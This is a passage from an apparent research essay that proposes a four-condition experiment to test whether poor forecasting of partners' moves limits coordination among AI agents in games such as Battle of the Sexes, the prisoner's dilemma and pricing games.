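A better test would run the same agents under four conditions. In the first, they would play as usual. In the second, they would forecast the partner's move before acting. In the third, they would spend the same amount of reasoning on something else, to control for the effect of extra reasoning. In the fourth, the researchers would give them an accurate forecast, which could be made by resetting the game, as Fish and colleagues did, and running the partner many times from the same point.

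If poor prediction holds agents back, joint results should improve when agents make their own forecasts and improve further when they are given accurate ones. If accurate forecasts make little difference, the problem is more likely to be unread messages, unclear responsibility or unwillingness to share. Comparing the results in each condition with those of a single coordinator and with the exact optimum would show how much of the loss better prediction can remove.

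The researchers should also vary how many agents receive the forecast. In Battle of the Sexes, an agent that correctly predicts a stubborn partner can give way, and both gain. If both agents receive the same prediction and give way, they fail to coordinate again. The one-round prisoner's dilemma would be a useful check, since an agent that takes its partner's move as given should defect whatever the forecast is. The score in a pricing game should include buyers' gains as well as sellers' profits, because a better forecast could raise the profits but lower the total. The partners should come from different developers, since two copies of the same agent may happen to share an arbitrary convention and appear to understand each other.
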